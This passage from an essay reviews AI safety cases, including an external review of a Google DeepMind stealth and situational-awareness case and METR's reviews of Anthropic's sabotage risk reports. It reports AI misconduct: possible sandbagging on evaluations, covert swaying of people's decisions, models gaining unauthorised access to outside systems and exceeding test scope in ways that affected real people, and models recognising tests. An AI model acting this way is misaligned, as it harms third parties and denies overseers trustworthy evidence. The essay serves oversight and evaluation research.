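2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

"Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" argues that a model would need to be very good at stealth and situational awareness to sabotage the company that built it, and that the model tested was not. The paper supports the first premise partly by comparing the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. For the second premise, it reports five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did badly on most of them.

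The second premise holds if the model lacks either ability. If an assessor were 80% confident that it lacked each one, and the two judgements were independent, she could be 96% confident that it lacked at least one. But the argument also needs the first premise, and if she were only 70% confident in that, her confidence in the whole argument would fall to 67%. The two judgements might also not be independent, because the same problem could make both sets of tests misleading. For instance, the model might deliberately underperform on both, which researchers call sandbagging.

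Phuong and colleagues raised that possibility themselves. They also noted that a model might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or have some other superhuman skill. Companies might supervise AI less closely than staff, partly to save money. The tests might be too specific, and few humans had taken them for comparison. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which Phuong and colleagues had already noted.

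Phuong and colleagues called their defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why those risks were acceptable. Assurance 2.0 requires both for any defeater left unresolved.

### Moderate support for the test results, weak support for safety

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They weighed the evidence as a likelihood ratio does, but gave their answers in five verbal grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

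| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the situational awareness that these tests measure | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

In each pair, the claim about what was measured has more support than the useful claim drawn from it. Similarly, testing a pump with simulated blockages gives better evidence that its alarm sounds in those tests than that it will sound on a ward. Google DeepMind had mainly tested the model alone, but employees would use it with tools, stored memory and information about their work, which might make up for some of what it lacked.

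The tests also provided less evidence than one might expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each independent test doubled the odds that the model lacked the ability, eleven would multiply those odds by 2,048, but three by only 8. Of the five stealth tests, two provided most of the support for the claim and two others counted weakly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without the people noticing.

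The reviewers did not publish numbers for the strength of the evidence, because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Numbers also could not settle the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who tried estimating the numbers said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful. The team also declined to assess overall confidence in the case, because the case's logic was not yet sound and its defeaters were unresolved.

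These verdicts depend partly on the standard the reviewers chose. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and the team set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They judged the argument as the basis for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or published it only as research. They praised it as unusually open about its structure and some of its weak points. But the argument did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

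Phuong clarified the top claim before the review began, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no reply from the company.

### Severe harm without stealth

The first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. The people involved had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed.

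How much these examples weaken the argument depends on what counts as severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues had not defined. The reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses of more than $1 billion. CrowdStrike's failure exceeded that threshold, but Knight Capital's did not. In another paper, Google DeepMind researchers reserved the term for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and by that standard even CrowdStrike's failure may not count.

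Both failures were also accidents, whereas the case was mainly about a model doing harm on purpose. But the top claim covered severe harm of any kind, and if an accidental mistake can get past ordinary checks, a deliberate harmful change presumably can too. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the top claim to covert harm in a specified setting or adding arguments about the other ways a model could do harm.

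One doubt from their first reading, which they did not have time to develop, was that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing. A model might have only some of this ability, which would raise the question of how much is dangerous.

### What does "very low" rest on?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several reports that grade risk in words. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same grade. But the main claims behind the grade had changed, as we can see from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer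 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

| Model | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes | Agree |
| Opus 4 | It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 | It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions | Mostly agree |
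| Opus 4.6 | Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 | Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult, given the safeguards | Agree |

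In 2025, Anthropic could argue that its model was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. This was no longer one of the main claims in the next report, and METR thought Anthropic had very little evidence for any upper limit on what the newer model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's own staff. Someone who compared only the two grades would not have known that the safety argument had lost one of its main claims.

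METR judges the quality of the reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the conclusion. For Opus 4.6, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind the overall grade but agreed with the grade. These two judgments are consistent because METR had other grounds for confidence. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have helped justify the release.

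METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be a sign of dangerous goals. Without that, readers can't tell what result would have changed the grade.

Anthropic told METR privately that one worrying experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

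### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" (quoted in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*). The grade "very low" therefore covered at least two levels of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

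It is hard to know how big a step that was, because METR had used both terms for much the same risk in its October 2025 review, "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also attaches grades to its subclaims. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It has four lines of evidence for this:

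- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- Anthropic thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Given the company's alignment assessment, it is "unlikely".

None of the four arguments supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four are independent routes to the same conclusion, their doubts multiply to about 0.2% under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule. If they overlap completely, the doubt stays at 15%. They probably overlap partly, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models also depends on Anthropic having been able to detect misalignment in them.

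ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also revised one of its chemical and biological risk grades for the worse, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Like the Nimrod safety case, which relied on a fire suppression system that wasn't there, the grade depended on a safeguard that nobody had checked closely enough.

### Incidents that came to light late

A record without major incidents is good evidence only if someone would have noticed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

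Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, after it had begun collecting files to share with METR. That incident happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not yet found it when METR reviewed the model in March. METR's statement was not wrong, because it was about public use, not tests. But the discovery shows that a developer can miss a serious incident for months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the record more convincing than it was in March.

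Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the runs do show that the model's own restraint was not enough in this setting.

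Tests are also weaker evidence if the model can recognise them. Anthropic reported signs that this recognition had influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

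Recognising tests could greatly weaken the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test and 99% of the time if it does. If the unsafe model never recognised tests, the safe model would be about 5 times as likely to pass (a likelihood ratio of 5). If the unsafe model recognised 43% of them, the ratio would fall to about 1.8.

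### What do outside evaluators now judge?

Arguments that a model is unable to do something are getting harder to support. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate long research projects fully and reliably. In November, METR (2026) was uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2 but similarly thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

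METR has disagreed with Anthropic more openly about automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the conclusion about risk in Anthropic's February report inadequately supported. It judged that a staff survey provided little evidence and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The August report fared better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that reports only "low risk" could leave readers unaware of such a disagreement.

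METR's access to evidence has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more confidential material. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, which makes this better-informed judgement harder for others to check.

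In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. This task is much wider than reviewing a document, and it could expose results that the company left out of the document.

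Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to do it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's published disagreements suggest it is willing to criticise the company, but they don't show that it would keep its authority if Anthropic objected. A regulator with legal powers would not depend on the company's permission.

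### Good design or clean tests?

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In their view, these researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they trust an engine mainly because its designers reduced the risks at every stage. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves decisions people have already made.

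They also question the usual reason for adopting safety cases, that other dangerous industries have used them successfully. That record gives AI developers little reason to expect the same success if they leave out the methods those industries rely on.

The criticism fits Google DeepMind's case well, and the external reviewers also complained that the case relied almost entirely on tests of the product. It contained no evidence, for instance, about how the company controls changes to its models or who has the authority to stop a deployment. The criticism fits Anthropic's reports less well, because some of their main claims are about training. AI researchers could also reply that they have to depend more on tests because nobody can design a model's behaviour as precisely as a turbine blade. That may be true, but then they should be less confident in the result.

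### Do the people deciding understand the argument?

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed assessing whether decision-makers understand the safety case. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that developers are now under pressure to work fast, and AI can produce a coherent document that no human has properly thought through.

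Their method uses two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Among other things, its writers must identify the simplifications in the argument and show that each is "true enough" for the purpose. In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, its framing, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters.

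Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Using the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, so it seems useful for finding gaps. They devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass would make better decisions. They also found that a company like the robot maker would benefit from a safety case for the AI model it was buying, but the leading developers do not currently provide one.
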